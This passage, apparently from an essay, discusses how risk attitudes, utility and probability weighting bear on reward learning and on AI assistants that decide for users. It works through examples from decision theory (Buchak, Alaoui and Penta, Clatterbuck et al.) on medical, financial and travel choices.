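Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage took this position in the 1950s, holding that $u$ only summarizes which gambles a person accepts. According to *What's in a u?* (Alaoui and Penta, 2025), Friedman preferred to call it a "choice-generating function". This view suits reward learning well because if two accounts of a person imply the same choice in every situation, a system will behave identically under both, and the developer can ignore the difference.

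But data from gambles alone don't cover every situation. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, retell Bengt Hansson's story about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a favorite book. He refuses to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none, and a decision analyst tells him that he is risk averse. He replies that he is neutral about risk but has no use for a second or third copy. A bookseller who values every copy equally but hates gambling would refuse the same swap. A reward learned only from their gambles could not predict that the bookseller would buy two more copies at a fair price and the gambler wouldn't.

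Friedman and Savage could reply that buying books is also a choice, so it belongs in the data. That is reasonable, but they would be conceding that choices without risk contain information about value that gambles lack. The economist Menahem Yaari wrote in 1987 that risk aversion and the diminishing value of wealth are "horses of different colors". In his theory, people value money linearly, and all their caution comes from probability weights. In 1982, James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin had kept expected utility but compared $u$ with a strength-of-preference scale, and treated only the extra curvature in $u$ as an attitude to risk.

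Alaoui and Penta show how expected utility itself can contain both parts. They imagine a second good, the yardstick, that a person can trade against money when nothing is uncertain. The person prefers whichever combination of money $m$ and yardstick $y$ has the larger total $f(m) + y$, so $f$ measures the value of money in units of the yardstick. If the amount of $y$ never affects which money gambles the person likes, then expected utility implies

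$$u(m) = g\big(f(m)\big), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-\alpha x}}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the person's attitude to "pure risk", and $g(x) = x$ when $\alpha$ is zero. A firm that maximizes profit has $f(m) = m$, but with a positive $\alpha$ it will still buy insurance.

This gives another explanation for the 30-dollar answer. A person who values every dollar equally and weighs probabilities correctly will also price an even chance of 100 dollars at 30 dollars if $\alpha$ is 0.018. The tradeoff method measures $u$, which combines $f$ and $g$, so it can't detect this. Only judgments without risk can isolate $f$, so it matters that the two kinds of scale agreed, on average, among the students near Paris.

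The weak point of this approach is that it needs a suitable yardstick. A firm can use money, but a person needs some other good whose every unit is worth the same to them and which doesn't affect their taste for gambles. Alaoui and Penta suggest using a proxy in practice, but it isn't obvious what the proxy would be for someone comparing chatbot answers.

Stefánsson and Bradley agree that value and risk attitude differ, but they treat risk attitudes as desires about chances, which people have alongside desires about outcomes. Someone can value 100 dollars at exactly twice as much as 50 and still prefer 50 dollars to a half chance of 100, because they don't much like half chances. Expected utility theory rules this out by assuming that a chance matters only as a means to its prize. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that this assumption is a claim about what is worth caring about, which consistency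 alone can't settle. They defend this reply at length in an earlier paper, *How Valuable are Chances?* If two patients need the same kidney and the hospital draws lots, the loser may still care that the draw was fair, although the half chance brought them nothing.

If they are right, a learned reward that drops risk attitudes has dropped part of what people want. A developer also couldn't measure a person's attitude to risk once and use it everywhere, because someone can care only about their average winnings at a casino and still be extremely careful with their health. An hour of questions about money would then correct only an annotator's answers about money.

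The drawback of this theory is that it rules out little. If each chance of each good can have its own desirability, choices about one lottery give little evidence about the next. Stefánsson and Bradley acknowledge a version of this problem. The prices that Tversky and Kahneman's students put on lotteries show how they traded chances for money, but not how their desire for chances or for money grew with the amount. A reward learner would need further assumptions to make progress.

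### Correcting the utilities or respecting the caution

Suppose a developer has nevertheless measured both $u$ and $w$ for a patient. Decision analysts have traditionally used expected utility both to infer utilities from a patient's answers and to calculate the best treatment. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) use it only for the calculation. They infer the utilities with prospect theory, which corrects for probability weighting and loss aversion, and then recommend the treatment with the highest expected utility. In their experiment, this correction eliminated the gap between the utilities from certainty equivalents and those from probability equivalents.

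The reason for returning to expected utility is that many people accept its rules when they think about them. Wakker, Timmermans and colleagues (1998), in *The Status of Preference Axioms in Expected Utility*, defend it as the basis for medical decisions. Its main rule, independence, says that if you prefer one treatment to another, you should still prefer it when there is some chance you will get neither, whatever happens instead. They attribute many violations to framing, anxiety, regret and preferences that people haven't fully formed, and they see resolving such violations as the main way decision analysis helps. If Oprea is right that much apparent probability weighting is error, their case is stronger.

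The philosopher Lara Buchak disagrees. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that beliefs and utilities leave something open, namely how much a person should give up in the best cases to be safer in the worst ones. Reasonable people can answer this differently. Her formula is the one for rank-dependent utility, with a risk function $r$ in place of $w$:

$$u_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{n} r(P_j)\,(u_j - u_{j-1})$$

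Here $u_j$ is the utility of the $j$-th worst outcome, and $P_j$ is the chance of getting that outcome or a better one. The worst outcome counts in full, and each improvement on it is weighted by $r(P_j)$. If $r(p) = p$, this is expected utility, and if $r(p) = p^2$, improvements that are less than certain get less weight than their probability.

Unlike $w$ in rank-dependent utility, which describes how people choose, $r$ belongs to an account of how they may rationally choose. For example, the Allais choices are not a mistake under $r(p) = p^2$ if five million dollars has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of one million.

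The two approaches can conflict over a single medical choice. Suppose an operation has a 50 percent chance of curing a patient, a 30 percent chance of giving partial relief and a 20 percent chance of making the illness worse. A cure has a utility of 1 and getting worse has a utility of 0. The patient says that partial relief is as good as a gamble with a 90 percent chance of a cure and a 10 percent chance of getting worse, and that their present condition is as good as a gamble with an 80 percent chance of a cure and a 20 percent chance of getting worse. We know from separate questions that the patient's weighting function is $w(p) = p^2$, and we assume no loss aversion. The corrected utilities are therefore $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for partial relief and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for the present condition.

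Expected utility gives the operation a value of $0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.74$, which is more than 0.64. Buchak's formula, with the patient's $w$ as $r$, gives it

$$0.8^2 \times 0.81 + 0.5^2 \times (1 - 0.81) = 0.57$$

which is less than 0.64. The table adds a learner that takes the patient's answers at face value.

| Method | Waiting | Operation | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at face value, then expected utility | 0.80 | 0.77 | Wait |
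| Corrected utilities, then expected utility | 0.64 | 0.74 | Operate |
| Corrected utilities, then Buchak's formula | 0.64 | 0.57 | Wait |

The face-value learner gives the same advice as Buchak's formula here, because its inflated utility for the present condition reproduces the patient's caution. The two always agree on operations that can only cure the patient or make things worse, but they can disagree when there is a third outcome. With a 40 percent chance of a cure, 45 percent of partial relief and 15 percent of getting worse, the face-value learner would narrowly recommend operating (0.805 against 0.80), while Buchak's formula would recommend waiting (0.62 against 0.64). So a reward model that wrongly assumes expected utility does not reliably keep or remove a person's caution.

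Asking the patient would help in choosing between the approaches. In Buchak's formula, the 20 percent chance of getting worse carries a weight of 36 percent. Some patients will be surprised to learn that they have been treating the risk as almost twice as large as it is, and will want the correction. Others will say that they meant to protect themselves from the worst outcome, so correcting their choices would overrule them. Bleichrodt and colleagues left room for this in their 2001 proposal, recommending the automatic correction for cases where an analyst can't work through the biases with the person. Hospitals often had no time for that conversation in 2001, but it is usually possible with a chatbot.

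The correction also has to be accurate. In the later experiment with students in Murcia, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that prospect theory improved on expected utility mainly where people compared a sure outcome with a gamble. It did not improve on expected utility where both options were gambles, and many of the decisions that people might hand to an AI system are choices between gambles.

Buchak's side also has a problem when decisions come in sequence. Suppose the same patient can first take a drug that cures half of all patients and does nothing for the rest. If the drug fails, the patient can stay in their present condition or have a different operation, which has a 75 percent chance of curing them and a 25 percent chance of making them worse.

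Before taking the drug, the patient compares two plans. Having the operation if the drug fails gives a total chance of a cure of 87.5 percent, with a value of $0.875^2 = 0.77$. Forgoing the operation has a value of $0.64 + 0.5^2 \times 0.36 = 0.73$, so the patient plans to have it. But once the drug has failed, the operation is worth only $0.75^2 = 0.56$, compared with 0.64 for forgoing it, and the patient refuses it, even though the plan had already allowed for the drug failing. Wakker and colleagues credit Peter Hammond with proving that principles which rule out such reversals lead to expected utility.

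A defender of Buchak could say that sensible patients anticipate the refusal and plan for it. That may be good advice for a person, but the designer of an AI system still has to decide whether the assistant should commit to the original plan or recalculate at every step. If it commits, it will book an operation that the patient no longer wants, and if it recalculates, it will abandon plans that the patient approved. An assistant that maximizes expected utility avoids this problem because it recommends the operation both times.

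### Acting on someone else's behalf

An assistant should not necessarily imitate the patient's caution, even if that caution is rational. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) contrasts two designs. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. With off-the-shelf tools, developers set the risk attitudes and users choose from a menu, much as employees choose a cautious or an aggressive pension fund.

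Which design is better depends partly on why risk attitudes matter to people. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet and wins. If the client values caution only as a way of getting money, they have lost nothing and should be pleased. If they also care about not being exposed to such risks, the adviser has deprived them of something even though the bet paid off. The second view fits Stefánsson and Bradley's theory and favors the proxy.

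Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards treating an AI system as a tool rather than as a proxy for its user. They argue that a proxy for a reckless user would be reckless too, which could harm other people, and that the developer would share the blame. They also doubt that anyone can measure an individual's risk attitude well enough to copy it.

A tool needs a default, though, and Buchak proposes that when we decide for someone whose risk attitude we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, if the seat belts in your car are broken, you need your passengers' permission to drive them, but you don't need it to arrive late because you were fixing the belts. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this default counts the harm of a loss but ignores the harm of a missed gain. To show how large a missed gain can be, they reproduce a table from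 the broker Charles Schwab in which $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest loss during that period was 14 percent in the conservative portfolio and 44 percent in the aggressive one. Someone who would gladly have accepted the greater risk has a legitimate complaint against an assistant that chose the conservative portfolio without asking.

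Asking users about their risk attitudes is therefore the better default where possible. In the paper's proposal, users first rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and their rating places them in one of five groups. The most cautious group gets to the airport six hours before an international flight, the middle group three hours, and the boldest one hour. The assistant can then adjust to what a user does in one area, such as travel, without changing how it handles others, such as investments.

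Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer this question because they consider self-reports and track records better evidence than choices between lotteries. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues surveyed 22,000 Germans and found that a general question about willingness to take risks was fairly reliable and predicted choices in an experiment with real payoffs. Lottery choices seem to be weaker evidence, since Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that people took more risks with imaginary money than with real money. Holt and Laury also found little agreement between tasks in their 2014 review, as did Pedroni and colleagues in the six tests they ran.

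This evidence supports the ranking for some purposes only. Some of it conflicts, since the German survey gains credibility from predicting lottery choices, while Holt and Laury's review found little sign that such choices explain the risks people say they take. More importantly, a measure can be reliable without separating the reasons for people's behavior. Suppose three travelers all reach the airport three hours early and rate their willingness to take risks as 4 out of 10. One likes reading at the gate, one can't bear to miss a flight, and one wrongly believes that security takes two hours. Their self-reports and behavior are identical, but only the third would want a better-informed assistant to choose a later time.

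Lottery choices are noisier, but they are the only one of the three kinds of data in which the researcher controls the odds. The 0-to-10 question is probably better for choosing a rough default, but it can't separate $u$ from $w$.

The classes can also produce strange decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest, as one way to define the classes, that the most cautious one could judge each action by its 5th-percentile outcome. An operation with a 4 percent chance of making the patient worse would then look harmless, because the bad outcome falls below the 5th percentile. At 6 percent, the operation would look as bad as certain harm. Buchak's formula avoids this sudden change but requires more data.

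### Many small decisions

An assistant may make thousands of choices for a person who would have made a few dozen alone. Clatterbuck and colleagues, like Rabin, point out that repetition can change whether people accept a bet. Many people would refuse an even chance of winning 1,000 dollars or losing 750, which gains 125 dollars on average, but would accept a hundred such bets. Wakker and colleagues state the general rule that if a decision recurs often enough and only the total matters, expected utility and its rivals all recommend maximizing the average gain each time. An assistant that copied its user's caution about each small bet would therefore leave the user worse off by the user's own standards.

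The rule depends on the total being what matters, which is often true of one person's small purchases but not of a thousand patients who each have one operation. If they all have the operation from the table, close to 200 will get worse, and a hospital that looks only at its totals faces almost no uncertainty. Each patient still has a 20 percent chance of getting worse, and someone else's cure doesn't make up for that. Health can't be shared out afterwards the way insurers share out money. The system's scale is therefore no reason to override a patient's caution. Wakker and colleagues make the related point that expected utility does not determine how to combine different people's interests. That requires a further ethical assumption, such as that we should add up everyone's utility or give priority to the worst off.

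An assistant that acts for many users can also need to be more cautious than any of them. Suppose it accepts the 1,000-dollar bet for 10,000 users. If a separate coin decides each bet, the users together will almost certainly gain about 1.25 million dollars. If every bet depends on the same event, such as one company's share price, they have an even chance of losing 7.5 million. Each user sees the same bet in both cases, so the developer can't use data about users' individual risk attitudes to determine which case applies.
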